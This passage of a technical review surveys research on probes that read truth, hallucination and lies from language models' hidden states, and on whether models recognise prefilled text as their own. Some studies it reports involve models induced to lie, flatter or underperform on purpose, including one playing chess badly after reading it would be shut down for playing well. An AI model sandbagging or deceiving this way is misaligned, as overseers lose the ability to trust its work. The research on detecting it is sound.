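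| Layer of OPT-6.7b | Supplied, cutoff 0.5 | Generated, cutoff 0.5 | Generated, new cutoff | Generated, AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 65.2% | 55.7% | 65.0% | 0.66 |
| 20 | 71.0% | 60.3% | 65.9% | 0.72 |
| 24 | 68.9% | 61.3% | 69.9% | 0.74 |
| 28 | 65.1% | 63.6% | 71.3% | 0.76 |
| 32 (last) | 64.5% | 61.9% | 70.5% | 0.76 |

Most of the apparent failure came from a misplaced cutoff. With the new cutoff, accuracy on generated sentences was about the same as on supplied ones or higher, except at layer 20. This comparison favours the generated sentences a little, because the supplied ones kept the standard cutoff and came from topics the probe hadn't seen. The generated test set also had only about 170 sentences, so each figure could easily be off by several points.

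The best layer also changed, from 20 for supplied statements to 28 for generated ones, and Azaria and Mitchell had no explanation. A researcher who chose a layer using only supplied statements would have picked one of the weaker layers for generated text.

Cutoffs can also go wrong when the share of false answers changes. *SHAM-Bench* (2026) found that a fine-tuned hallucination detector tended to reproduce the hallucination rate of its training set, whatever the rate in the test set. These detectors were not described as activation probes, but a logistic probe can have the same problem because its constant b partly reflects the mix of training answers. Suppose a share π of the training answers are true and a share π′ of the new ones are, and nothing else changes. The correct adjustment is

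b′ = b + log[π′ / (1 − π′)] − log[π / (1 − π)]

If half the training answers are true but nine in ten new answers are, b should rise by log 9, or about 2.2. An answer that the old probe scored 0.5 should then score 0.9. A change in the share of true answers can't explain the result for OPT-6.7b, because about half the sentences were true in both sets. The training falsehoods may instead have been so implausible that the probe classified almost any sensible sentence as true.

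### More plausible mistakes

Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues (2025), in *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?*, first reproduced the original results closely, then replaced supplied falsehoods such as "The zebra uses flying for locomotion" with more believable ones. They measured each statement's perplexity, which is higher for text the model assigns a lower probability. They kept a fact only if the true version was among the 10% of candidates with the lowest perplexity. The false version's perplexity then had to be less than 10% above the true version's. For the symbol of tantalum, for example, the original false answer was Cs and the new one was Tm.

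On the five rebuilt topics, the best probe for Llama 2-7b averaged about 83% accuracy on the original statements and 74% on the new ones with the same training data. Training on the new statements instead raised the latter only to 77%. For OPT-6.7b, accuracy fell from about 72% to 65%, and the new training data didn't help. More plausible falsehoods were harder to detect, but a probe trained on implausible ones still worked on them.

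The same approach was only slightly better than chance on sentences the models generated. Servedio and colleagues had each model answer each trivia question ten times in full sentences, and kept the questions it got right about half the time. GPT-4o mini labeled the answers by comparing them with the reference answer. For OPT-6.7b, a probe trained on the original supplied statements was 54% to 58% accurate, depending on the layer. A probe trained on other generated answers did hardly any better, at 56% to 58%, and the figures for Llama 2-7b were 56% to 59%. Choosing a new cutoff didn't help.

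Since training on generated answers made so little difference, the supplied training data can't be the main cause of this failure. The choice of questions probably matters more. Keeping only questions with a roughly even mix of right and wrong answers prevents a probe from succeeding by recognising easy questions. It also selects questions on which the model had no settled answer.

The procedure may also have made the probe less accurate. The dataset contains the answers and their labels but not the questions, so the models apparently processed each answer without its question. If so, the hidden states differed from those during generation, even though the models had written the answers. The probe also read the last token, where Orgad and colleagues had found a weaker signal than at the tokens of the exact answer.

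### Edited mistakes and sampled ones

A model can make mistakes that swapping facts won't reproduce. In an example from Azaria and Mitchell, a model writes that the town of Tiztoutine is in "the republic of". The town is in Morocco, a kingdom, so the sentence no longer has a correct ending, and the model adds "Niger".

CH-Wang and colleagues directly compared edited and sampled mistakes in more than 15,000 annotated responses from three tasks. In each task, the model had to rely on a source: a news article to summarise, a sentence of background knowledge for a conversation, or a list of facts about a restaurant to describe. Llama-2-13B generated one set of responses, and annotators marked anything the source didn't support.

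The other set consisted of responses written by people, half of which were made wrong by editing either the response or its source. For the news task, the researchers used an existing set of summaries with errors inserted. For the other two tasks, they edited the source instead of the response. For example, one reply called Elvis one of the most famous musicians of the century, and the edited source described him as one of the least known.

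They scored the probes by F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged responses that are really hallucinated) with recall (the share of hallucinated responses that the probe flags):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Flagging every response as hallucinated gives perfect recall and a precision equal to the share of hallucinated responses, r, so F1 is 2r/(1 + r). On the edited sets, where r is one half, this is 0.67. For the generated sets, CH-Wang and colleagues report the F1 of random guessing, with the probability of flagging a response chosen to maximize F1.

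| | News summaries | Conversation | Restaurants |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tested on generated responses** | | | |
| Weighted coin | 0.43 | 0.79 | 0.71 |
| Probe trained on edited responses | 0.66 | 0.83 | 0.71 |
| Probe trained on generated responses | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| **Tested on edited responses** | | | |
| Flagging everything | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Probe trained on generated responses | 0.17 | 0.90 | 0.94 |
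| Probe trained on edited responses | 0.86 | 0.95 | 0.99 |

On restaurant descriptions, the probe trained on edited responses was almost perfect on other edited responses but no better than the coin on generated ones. In conversation, it scored 0.83 on generated replies, which was only slightly better than the coin because 70% of those replies contained a hallucination. The news probe transferred best. Its lead over the coin was about 70% as large as that of a probe trained on generated summaries, even though it had fewer training examples.

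Probes trained on a model's real mistakes detected artificial ones well on the conversation and restaurant data, and better than probes trained on artificial mistakes detected real ones. On the news summaries, however, the F1 was 0.17, which means the probe caught only about a tenth of the edited errors.

CH-Wang and colleagues suggest that different annotation rules may have caused this. The cutoff could also be responsible, because only 28% of the generated summaries contained a hallucination, compared with half of the edited ones. F1 depends on the cutoff, so it can't show whether the probe could no longer rank the summaries or only flagged too few of them.

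Some kinds of error are also easier to detect than others. On the edited news summaries, probes at every layer were better at detecting claims missing from the source than claims that contradicted it. A probe's score can therefore fall simply because a new test set contains more contradictions.

### Another model's answers

CH-Wang and colleagues also gave Llama-2-13B's responses to the 7B and 70B versions of Llama 2 and trained probes on those models' hidden states. They found no significant difference in performance, although neither model had written the responses.

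Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, tested this more widely. They asked five models of 7 to 70 billion parameters for long, detailed answers on subjects such as science, famous people and court cases. Claude 4 Sonnet then searched the web for each name, date and citation and labeled it as supported or not. With Llama-3.3-70B, a linear probe separated invented details from real ones with an AUC of 0.87, compared with 0.71 for the best measure based on the model's uncertainty.

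For the comparison between models, the researchers trained a probe for each model on that model's own answers, then tested it on those and the other models' answers. Its AUC was typically 0.02 to 0.04 lower on the other models' answers than on the model's own. They also trained a probe for Mistral-Small-24B on answers by Llama-3.1-8B, and its AUC was within 0.02 of the AUC of a probe trained on Mistral's own answers. In that experiment, supplied answers were almost as useful for training as generated ones, presumably because the two sets contained similar mistakes.

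Training the probes in this comparison also adjusted the model's weights slightly through small added matrices (LoRA), so the probes didn't read an unaltered model. The signal they share could also be partly in the wording, since none of the main baselines was a classifier that used only the text. Still, these probes needed little of whatever else a model may register about its own writing.

Model size affected the probes' performance more than whether the model had written the answer itself. Probes on larger models did better on every model's answers, although these probes also had more adjustable weights. All the probes did better on answers written by smaller models. Obeso and colleagues suggest that a large model may state correct facts that a smaller one hasn't learned and so can't recognise as true.

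### A change of task

Changing the task lowered probe performance more than changing the author did, even when all the text was generated. Obeso and colleagues trained linear probes on Llama-3.1-8B, using either short trivia answers or long ones. Probes trained on long answers lost less than 0.05 in AUC on short answers. Probes trained on short answers stayed about 0.10 behind on long ones, however many training examples they were given. This matters for supplied answers, which are usually short because short answers are easier to write and check.

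CH-Wang and colleagues got mixed results when they trained probes on one of their three tasks and tested them on another.

| Tested on generated | Weighted coin | Trained on the same task | Trained on one other task |
|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries | 0.43 | 0.70 | 0.65 to 0.67 |
| Conversation | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.81 to 0.84 |
| Restaurants | 0.71 | 0.86 | 0.06 to 0.71 |

They conclude that their probes don't generalise across tasks. The restaurant results fit that conclusion, but on news summaries the probes from other tasks did almost as well as the one trained on them. The 0.06 came from the probe trained on news, which must have flagged almost nothing.

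*Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues, 2025) shows that a detector can score well on a mixture of tasks by identifying the task, if some tasks produce more hallucinations than others. In RAGTruth, the collection of answers based on documents, Llama-2 7B hallucinated in 86% of its descriptions of businesses, 52% of its answers to questions and 46% of its summaries. A rule that flags only the business descriptions gets an AUC of 0.71. SAPLMA had a reported AUC of 0.70, and a more elaborate method, ReDeEP, reached 0.73 to 0.75.

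Within single tasks, one version of ReDeEP scored only 0.64 on questions, 0.58 on summaries and, worse than guessing, 0.40 on business descriptions. A probe could identify the business descriptions perfectly, probably because their prompts contain JSON data. A high score may reflect how the test was assembled, as Hussain and Kantarcioglu found with other datasets.

Dubanowska and colleagues then trained detectors on RAGTruth and tested them on the model's own answers to SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages. For Llama-2 7B, a linear probe had an AUC of 0.51, ReDeEP 0.52 and SAPLMA 0.55. These AUCs could not have fallen far before reaching chance, since even linear probes chosen separately for each RAGTruth task had reached only 0.64 to 0.69.

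Obeso and colleagues' probes, by contrast, did well on two kinds of material they weren't trained on. The linear probe for Llama-3.1-8B had an AUC of 0.86 on long medical answers and 0.85 on maths problems, though on maths a score based on how much sampled answers differed in meaning did equally well. The models in the two studies were nearly the same size, at 8 billion and 7 billion parameters, so size can't explain the contrast with Dubanowska and colleagues' results. Obeso and colleagues trained on about 25,000 varied samples and marked the exact words that were wrong, whereas Dubanowska and colleagues' linear probes had one label for a whole response and read only its last token. Each of these differences could matter, and no experiment has varied them one at a time on the same data.

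### When the labels change

A probe may also seem to fail because "false" means something different in the new test. CH-Wang and colleagues counted a statement as a hallucination if the source didn't support it, even if it was true. If a summary correctly adds that the Nubian goat is a British breed, but the source doesn't support this, the statement counts as a hallucination. A probe trained on true and false statements should still score it as true.

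The annotators' rules also had no exact equivalent in the edited data. In the conversation task, they marked a reply as a hallucination if it gave only an opinion, such as "yea it is pretty hard", and used nothing from the source. If the reply also used the source correctly, they ignored the opinion. Changing a fact in the source sentence doesn't produce errors of this kind, so a probe trained on the edited replies had little chance to learn this rule.

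The probes agreed with the final labels better than a professional annotator did, scoring 0.75 on news summaries against the annotator's 0.55, even though the annotator had studied the training labels and practised with feedback. The difficulty of checking a summary against a long article may explain much of the gap, but the probes may also have learned conventions that the annotator applied less consistently.

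Free text is harder to label than a sentence made from a table. Azaria and Mitchell's checkers all rejected the claim that Lima gets an average of one hour of sunshine a day, though it is true in winter. A person who checked 50 of Obeso and colleagues' automatic labels agreed with 84% of them. In a separate test with 904 errors inserted into rewritten Wikipedia passages, their labeling system found 81% of the errors and wrongly flagged 16% of the unchanged details. Labeling mistakes limit what a probe can learn and make its measured performance less reliable.

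Even with the better LoRA probes, Obeso and colleagues don't consider their method ready for practical use. At a setting that wrongly flagged 10% of the real details, it caught about 70% of the invented ones. When they used a probe to stop a model from giving doubtful answers, a meaningful reduction in errors also meant losing about half the correct answers. The method can also miss false claims that wrongly connect real people or events, because no single name or date is invented.

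### Training on the model's own lies

If the mismatch between supplied and generated text were the main problem, training on generated text should largely solve it. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) tested this idea on lie detection in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, a study from Anthropic and its fellowship programme. Their detectors were models fine-tuned to answer a question about a transcript, such as "Did you lie?", rather than probes on hidden states.

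The researchers created 12 situations that led models to contradict what they said elsewhere. To get factual lies, they asked the model a question neutrally and then again under pressure, such as by having it act as a family's public relations representative. In other situations, a model played chess badly after reading that it would be shut down for playing too well, or gave a false reason for choosing an answer that the prompt had marked with a star. The researchers collected about 200,000 labeled examples from eight model families.

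They then fine-tuned Gemma 3 models of up to 27 billion parameters on half the types of lie and tested them on both halves. The AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on familiar types but reached only 0.70 to 0.75 on new ones, barely better than asking a model without this fine-tuning. Neither more training nor combining more datasets closed the gap.

Training a detector on generated text is therefore not enough to make it generalise. The result doesn't show whether generated text is better than supplied text, because testing that would require a matched detector trained only on supplied lies. It also doesn't show that probes would fail in the same way. Hopkins and colleagues note that methods based on internal representations might do better, but would have their own generalisation problems.

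How similar two situations looked was a better guide than the researchers' categories to whether a detector trained on one would work on the other. A detector trained on models denying that they could draw pictures with text characters also worked on models deliberately playing chess badly. In both cases, the model pretends to be less able than it is. Training on factual lies didn't help with role-play.

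Hopkins and colleagues offer three possible explanations. A model may have no access to the cause of its own answer, so it can't learn to report that the star influenced it. Some of the "lies" may be automatic reactions to a cue, as when an unsure model changes its answer because the user disagrees. Or a role may change what the model treats as true, in which case the contradiction isn't a lie.

Some labels were also doubtful. At first, the researchers counted any change towards the user's opinion as giving in, although some answers would have changed by chance. When GPT-5 reviewed the examples with the full background information, about a quarter of all labels changed, including 46% of those in the category where models judged text presented as their own.

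*The Impact of Off-Policy Training Data on Probe Generalisation* (2025) uses activation probes to compare supplied responses with three kinds that the model generated: naturally, after an instruction to behave in a certain way, or because the situation gave it an incentive to. Probes for behaviour visible in the text still worked well when the data changed, but probes for deception, flattery and deliberate underperformance were much less robust. The paper recommends testing these less robust probes on responses the model had an incentive to produce, to predict whether the probes will fail in real use.

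## Does the model treat supplied words as its own?

Chat models respond differently to text they wrote than to text from elsewhere. Feeding a model's own answer back to it produces the same hidden states as generating that answer did, so the difference can come only from the words and how well they fit the model's predictions. Text from elsewhere usually fits worse. A supplied answer can therefore put a model in a different internal state from an answer it would have given, and this could affect a truth reading.

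### Entropy and surprise

Asvin G. and Lindsey measured this reaction with two quantities. Entropy is how spread out the next-token probabilities are, and surprise is how unlikely the token just processed was:

H = −Σᵥ pᵥ ln pᵥ and S = −ln p(token)

The sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary, and entropy and surprise are both measured in nats. Entropy is 0 if one token is certain and 0.69 if two tokens each have a probability of one half. If the model gives "Hartford" a probability of 0.9 and "Bridgeport" 0.001, the surprise is 0.11 for "Hartford" and 6.9 for "Bridgeport".

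A token with probability p has surprise −ln p. When a model samples at temperature 1, that token turns up a fraction p of the time, so the average surprise equals the entropy. This need not hold for text from elsewhere, so a run of tokens much more surprising than the entropy implies is a sign that they came from another source.

On its own chat replies, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct had a median entropy of 0.02 nats, which means it was nearly certain of most tokens. On web text the median was 1.74 nats, roughly the entropy of a choice among six equally likely tokens. Since web text also differs from chat in subject and format, Asvin G. and Lindsey ran a closer comparison. Five chat models answered the same 20 questions, such as "How do vaccines work?", and each model then processed all five models' answers in the assistant's turn. Every model had its lowest average entropy on its own answers, so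 the result can't be explained by one model's text being easy for all of them to predict.

The advantage grew with model size, from close to zero at about 2 billion parameters to between 0.1 and 0.4 nats at about 70 billion. Many of the probing results in earlier sections come from models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, where the advantage should be small.

The advantage also depends on training. The researchers tested copies of OLMo-3 32B saved at different stages, each on text it had generated itself. After pretraining there was essentially no advantage. Fine-tuning on example replies produced one, but only in the assistant's turn. Training the model to favour the better of two replies then extended the advantage to text outside that turn, and reinforcement learning widened it. The fine-tuning and preference stages mostly use text from other sources, so a model doesn't need training on its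 own output to react to it differently.

### How surprise affects the next prediction

One possible cause is that unsurprising text makes a model more confident about what follows. To test this, Asvin G. and Lindsey kept a context fixed, appended one token at a time from different ranks of the model's predictions, and measured the entropy H′ of the next distribution. The change roughly followed a straight line:

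(H′ − H) / H ≈ a · (S − H) / H + β

Entropy rose after a token more surprising than expected and fell after a less surprising one. The slope a was similar for the base model on web text and for the chat model on both web text and conversations. The constant β was near zero on web text but strongly negative in conversations, so entropy there fell even after a token exactly as surprising as expected. Part of that fall may be because the added token in the conversations was always the first of the reply, and choosing an opening word rules out many continuations.

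The researchers also found directions in Llama's hidden states that track surprise. Pushing the states towards high surprise raised the output entropy, and pushing them towards low surprise reduced it. So the model computes roughly how unexpected each token was, and its later predictions depend on the result. This happens for any unexpected token, including an unlikely one the model sampled itself.

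### Different directions for own and foreign text

The least expected result is that the model stores this information in different directions for its own replies and for another model's. The researchers sorted Llama's hidden states by surprise or entropy and averaged the states in each range, which gave a curve from low values to high ones. They did this with Llama's own replies, then replaced those with replies from a small Qwen model and repeated the analysis, still using Llama and the same chat format. The two sets of curves lay nearly at right angles, so a probe trained to detect surprise in one kind of text might detect very little of it in the other.

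This doesn't necessarily mean that the model keeps an internal label for authorship. The replacement replies came from a 3-billion-parameter model, which probably wrote worse and in a different style from a 70-billion-parameter one, and either difference could change the hidden states. A comparison with a model of similar size would be more informative. The model also doesn't seem to use the entropy directions much. Steering along the direction from Llama's own text, across a range of 0.93 nats, changed the output entropy in chat by only 0.04.

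### Prefills that change the subject

A model's topic can also be settled before it writes a word. Asvin G. and Lindsey asked models to "Think of a food and explain why you find it interesting", and made seven similar requests on subjects such as sports and inventions. Across 50 attempts at each request, the chat model repeatedly chose the same few topics, while the base model's choices varied much more.

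The researchers then prefilled the start of the reply with words such as "Haggis is", taken from the model's own reply to a request to describe haggis. After that request, the prefill is exactly what the model would have written, but after the open request it conflicts with the food the model was about to choose. Entropy over the rest of the reply was higher after the open request in all eight domains.

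An open request might leave more uncertainty about the rest of the reply, whatever the topic. The base model's lower entropy after the open request is some evidence against this. A better control would prefill the food the model was going to choose anyway.

In another experiment, Llama answered a question and then judged whether someone had prewritten the start of its reply. The system prompt stated that this happened half the time. To find out what the judgement depended on, the researchers altered the cache that stores the model's computations on the question. For example, after Llama had answered an open-ended request with a reply that began with prewritten text about haggis, they replaced the cached entries for that request with those for "Describe haggis".

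In the five domains where the model reliably noticed short prefills, its probability for the verdict "prefilled" was 0.56 to 0.99 before the swap. The swap reduced it to below 0.01 in four of them and to 0.16 in the fifth. When the model had answered the open request without a prefill, the same swap made it disown its reply in all eight domains, though the researchers tried several timings and counted a success if any of them worked.

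The swap changed the verdict even when the researchers made it after the model had finished its answer. The hidden states on the answer were the same as before, so the model must make the deciding comparison when it is about to give its verdict. The researchers also split the effect of the swap into a part along the entropy and surprise directions and a part at right angles to them. The first part alone changed nothing, and the second reproduced the whole effect. Explicit detection therefore uses a different mechanism from the one that links surprise to entropy.

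Asvin G. and Lindsey describe the comparison as between the answer and a stored intention, but the swapped entries also contain the question. An essay on haggis fits "Describe haggis" better than an open request, and a model could detect this difference without having stored any plan.

### Planting an intention

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2025) had separated the plan from the question more cleanly, using Anthropic's Claude models. The prompt gave the model a sentence, such as "The painting hung crookedly on the wall", and asked which word came to mind. Lindsey prefilled an unrelated word, such as "bread", as its answer, then asked, "Did you mean to say that, or was it an accident?" The models usually replied that it was an accident.

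Lindsey then repeated the test while adding a "bread" vector to the model's activations on the sentence. To make the vector, Lindsey recorded the model's state just before it replied to "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average state for other words. When the vector was added before the prefill, Claude Opus 4.1 often accepted "bread" as intended and made up a reason for it. Adding the vector on the follow-up question instead had no similar effect.

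The result suggests that the model compares the word with something it computed earlier. That could be a prediction of its own reply, but the vector might also have made the sentence seem to be about bread. Lindsey found that the model could still copy the sentence correctly, which rules out the crudest version of the second explanation. The effect was strongest slightly past the middle layer and larger in Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 than in the other Claude models.

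### How often models notice

In both experiments, the researchers asked about the odd text directly. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, studied how reliably models notice less obvious prefills. They used harmless choices, such as between indie games and blockbusters, where a model gave the same answer to seven phrasings of the question. They then inserted text arguing for the other option into the model's reasoning, its answer or an earlier turn, and asked the model whether it had written everything attributed to it.

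Claude Opus 4.5 noticed 9% to 35% of these prefills, depending on where the text was, and never disowned an unaltered reply. With the most helpful instructions, it noticed 95% of the changes to its reasoning. The lower figures are therefore a minimum for what the model can do, and the 95% figure depends on telling it what to look for.

A model can also return to its usual preference without identifying the inserted text as foreign. This behavior, called resistance, had almost no correlation with detection across models (r = 0.08). When another model rephrased the inserted reasoning, Anthropic's models were much more likely to detect it, but the rephrasing had little consistent effect on resistance. Resistance depended mostly on whether the text argued against the model's preference.

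Models that seemed to detect supplied text sometimes relied on irrelevant clues. The software that reloaded conversations had left hidden formatting tags in text by GPT-5.2, and Claude Opus 4.5 cited those tags as evidence that the text wasn't its own. Several models were more likely to claim programming work as their own if it had succeeded than if it had failed. Claude Opus 4.6 disowned nearly all the programming work, including most of its own successes.

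When Wang and colleagues just asked models to continue a conversation with a replaced turn, the models almost never remarked on the replacement. This is closer to how readings are usually taken, with no question about authorship. But the study covered only behaviour, so a model that doesn't mention the mismatch may still register it internally.

### A direction for "I wrote this"

Ackerman and Panickssery (2025), in *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8B-Instruct*, looked for signs of authorship in the model's hidden states. They first tested whether Llama3-8B-Instruct, a small chat model from 2024, could recognise its own summaries and continuations. When shown one text at a time, it assigned a higher probability to having written its own text than to having written a person's in 52% to 66% of comparisons, depending on the dataset (chance is 50%).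 The base model performed at chance. When shown two texts of equal length, the chat model could tell its own from a person's but had little or no ability to tell it from another chat model's.

The researchers took 290 pairs of texts that the model had attributed correctly and subtracted its average internal state on the texts by people from its average state on the texts it had written. Adding the resulting direction at layer 16 while the model answered could make it say it had written any given text, and subtracting the direction could make it say it hadn't. Removing the direction cut how often it claimed authorship from about 50% to under 30%. Adding the direction at that layer had no effect on an unrelated yes-no task, so the direction didn't just make the model say yes.

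In another test, the researchers added the direction only to the tokens of the text being judged, not at the answer position. The model then identified that text as its own more often, including when it had to choose between two texts. In effect, they made the same words look more or less like the model's own.

The texts that scored highest on the direction were cheerful and conversational, and those that scored lowest were unpleasant or technical. The direction may therefore be closer to "the kind of thing a chat assistant writes" than to "I wrote this". The model also relied little on predictability when judging authorship. Its judgements had a correlation of at most 0.16 with the relative predictability of the two texts, although relying on predictability would usually have made them more accurate. This fits the later finding that explicit judgements and the entropy effect have different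 mechanisms.

### The same mistake in two turns

The position of supplied words in a conversation matters too. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, gave 14 open-weight models the same mistake, such as "The answer is 3" for 1 + 1, either in the user's message or as a prefill in the model's own turn. The measure is

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy after the mistake in its own turn) / (accuracy after the mistake in the user's turn)

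If a model reaches the right answer 28% of the time in the first case and 80% in the second, its blind spot is 0.65. The average across the models was 0.645. Adding "Wait" after the prefilled mistake reduced the blind spot by 89%, so the models generally had the knowledge to correct the mistake.

Tsui also took the average difference between the hidden states on the two copies of the mistake. Subtracting it from the states on a prefilled mistake made two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, more likely to correct the mistake. Tsui computed the average difference on one set of maths problems, and it worked on others too. But the model wrote neither copy, so the effect comes from whose turn the mistake is in, as Tsui points out, and not from who wrote it. The result shows that a model can process an error without acting on it, but Tsui didn't test whether a truth probe would score the two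 copies differently.

### What the model can infer

These results are all consistent with the rule that identical tokens in an identical context produce identical hidden states. A detector that flagged a typed "Hartford" would also flag the same word in the same place if the model had sampled it.

The model can only infer whether it wrote a text, using clues such as style, predictability, formatting and agreement with earlier computations. It can mistake supplied text for its own, or its own text for someone else's, as when Claude Opus 4.6 denied doing programming work that it had done. The experiments that changed a model's judgment of authorship without changing the text altered its activations or its cache, so the model no longer processed the same tokens in the same way.

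A one-word answer has almost no style that could show who wrote it. The main remaining cue is how well the word fits the model's predictions, so "Bridgeport" should register as odd whether a researcher typed it or the model generated it once in a thousand samples.

### What this could do to a truth reading

Suppose a poor fit adds a vector δ to the hidden state h on an answer. A linear probe with weights w then gives

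w · (h + δ) = w · h + w · δ

If δ is at right angles to w, the score doesn't change. Otherwise, the effect depends on which answers receive the shift. In the invented example from earlier, w was (3, −1), the threshold was 8, and Hartford, New Haven and Bridgeport scored 10, 7 and 5. A δ of (−2, 0) lowers a score by 6. If all three answers fit badly, all three shift, and they score 4, 1 and −1. Their order is the same, but the probe now classifies Hartford as false. If the model would have written "Bridgeport" itself, only the other two answers shift, and Bridgeport scores highest, with 5 to Hartford's 4.

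The second case is more serious for hidden knowledge, because the correct answer there is by definition one the model would hardly ever write. In the experiment by Gekhman and colleagues, the probe still ranked many of these answers first despite any such penalty, but the penalty could have kept it from ranking others first.

A larger problem would arise if the direction for truth rotated between text the model wrote and text it was given, as the directions for surprise seem to. A probe trained on one kind of text would then fail on the other. Obeso and colleagues found that probes lost little performance when moved from one model's answers to another's, which makes a large rotation unlikely, at least for invented details in long answers.

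Von Klinski and colleagues came closest to measuring this when they tested probes on role-play. They had three models answer factual questions normally and then as one of 15 characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther. In the first test, each answer followed the prompt that had produced it. In the second, the researchers prefilled both answers after the character's prompt, so the true answer was one the model would not have given there. The table shows AUROCs for some of the probes on Llama 3.3 70B.

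| What the probe learned from | Each answer after its own prompt | Both answers after the character's prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Simple facts, including answers that break instructions | 0.980 | 0.976 |
| Simple facts in chat format | 0.899 | 0.885 |
| Stories with a reason to lie or be honest | 0.941 | 0.819 |
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 |
| Replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 |

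The false answers followed the same prompt in both tests, so their hidden states were the same apart from rounding. Every change in the table must therefore come from the true answers. For the last two probes, when the true answers were moved to a context where they didn't belong, they scored lower than the false ones more than half the time.

But the move changed several things at once. The true answers became unlikely, they broke the instruction to play the character, and the prompt no longer revealed which answer was true, a clue some probes may have relied on in the first test. On Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe passed separate tests for likelihood, for following instructions and for a character's private belief, yet it scored only 0.171 with both answers after the character's prompt. Something else must have caused the low score, possibly that the true answer was out of character.

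The AUROC of the probe in the top row barely fell, so a probe can still detect truth when all these changes are made together. But the AUROC was so close to 1 that the true answers' scores could have fallen a good deal without dropping below those of the false answers.

Another comparison varied who wrote the conversation leading up to a reading. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) describes how directions that separate factual from non-factual answers can flip as a conversation proceeds. Most of its conversations were scripts written elsewhere. When the researchers repeated the user's side of a conversation about consciousness and let the model write its own replies, the changes were qualitatively similar. In a script where two models argued about whether they were conscious, the readings changed back and forth depending on which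 side the model was playing. This suggests that the role matters more than who wrote the lines, though the researchers compared scripted replies with the model's own in only one conversation.

None of these experiments isolates the effect of apparent authorship on a truth reading. Researchers could do so by adding Ackerman and Panickssery's direction to the tokens of supplied true and false answers and measuring how much a truth probe's scores change. The words, their truth and their likelihood would stay the same, and only their resemblance to the model's own writing would change. The researchers would also have to check that the direction doesn't overlap with the probe's weights, because any overlap would change the score arithmetically, regardless of how the model processed the addition.

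## Does a reading show what the model believes?

Suppose a probe scores "Hartford" high and "Bridgeport" low as the capital of Connecticut, and does as well on thousands of other questions. It is tempting to conclude that the model believes Hartford is the capital, but that conclusion needs five premises:

1. The probe separates true supplied answers from false ones.
2. The feature it decodes tracks truth, and not something that merely tends to go with truth.
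3. The model uses that feature when it produces text.
4. The feature stays consistent across phrasings, logically related statements and contexts.
5. The feature is the model's own verdict, and not its representation of what some speaker thinks.

Murray Shanahan argued in 2022 that a bare language model only predicts which words follow which, so it "believes" things only in the loose sense that an encyclopedia "knows" things. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, reply that this confuses what a system was trained to do with how it does it. Evolution selected humans for leaving descendants, and humans track the truth about many things because doing so helps them survive and reproduce. A model might likewise track truth because that helps it predict text, as the small model of Ravfogel and colleagues does. Whether large models do the same is then an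 empirical question.

### What a belief would have to do

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four criteria for calling an internal representation belief-like. Accuracy requires the representation to be mostly right on questions where one would expect the model to have true beliefs. Coherence requires it to be consistent with logic and probability, so that a high score for "Paris is in France" comes with a low score for "Paris is not in France". Uniformity requires one decoding method to work across subjects. Use requires the model to rely on the representation when it computes its output, as one relies on a belief. All four come in degrees, and Herrmann and Levinstein think none is enough alone.

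Accuracy measures whether a probe matches the facts, so it can penalize a probe for correctly detecting a false belief. If a model believed that Bridgeport was the capital, a perfect belief detector would score "Bridgeport" high, and the researcher would count that as a mistake. Herrmann and Levinstein respond with the principle of charity, which the philosophers Donald Davidson and David Lewis used to explain how we interpret other people. Someone interpreting a speaker of an unknown language starts with simple matters, such as whether it is raining, and assumes that the speaker is mostly right about them. False beliefs can be identified later, once the method works on these easy cases.

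A belief detector should also allow for the model having no belief either way. Nobody believes that the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, or that it is odd, but a two-way probe has to classify either statement as true or false. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* proposes a probe with more than two classes.

### Accurate, but about what?

Levinstein and Herrmann trained probes like those of Azaria and Mitchell on LLaMA 30b, a 2023 model. The probes were 69% to 97% accurate on topics left out of the training set, and about 82% accurate on scientific facts. When they negated the statements, turning "The earth orbits the sun" into "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", the same probes were right only 37% to 41% of the time, worse than guessing. Adding the original facts and 550 negated statements about companies to the training set raised accuracy on the negated facts to only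 53% to 60%.

The probes had probably learned something like "true and contains no negation". Better training data can fix that fault, as the later probes of Marks and Tegmark showed. Levinstein and Herrmann's main worry is about the limits of any labeled training data. To train a probe, a researcher needs statements that everyone can label with confidence, which excludes "We are morally responsible for our choices" and most claims about economics or the future. Among the remaining statements, the true ones are also the ones that are easily verified online, commonly believed and accepted by the scientific community, so no amount of testing on settled facts can show which of these properties the probe detects.

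Researchers can separate many of these explanations one at a time, using the controls for wording, likelihood and instructions described earlier. Whether a probe detects truth or general acceptance hardly matters for the capital of Connecticut, but it matters a great deal if someone uses the probe to find out what a model thinks about a disputed question, where nobody can check the answer.

### Does the model use what the probe finds?

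Even a feature that tracks truth perfectly might not be a belief. Levinstein and Herrmann imagine a person who forecasts stock prices by asking an uncle who is always wrong and reversing his answers. The forecasts are accurate and based entirely on what the uncle says, but the uncle doesn't believe them or use them when he buys stocks. A probe could be doing the same with a language model. It is trained to find whatever weighting of the model's hidden states produces correct labels, and the model may do nothing similar with those states.

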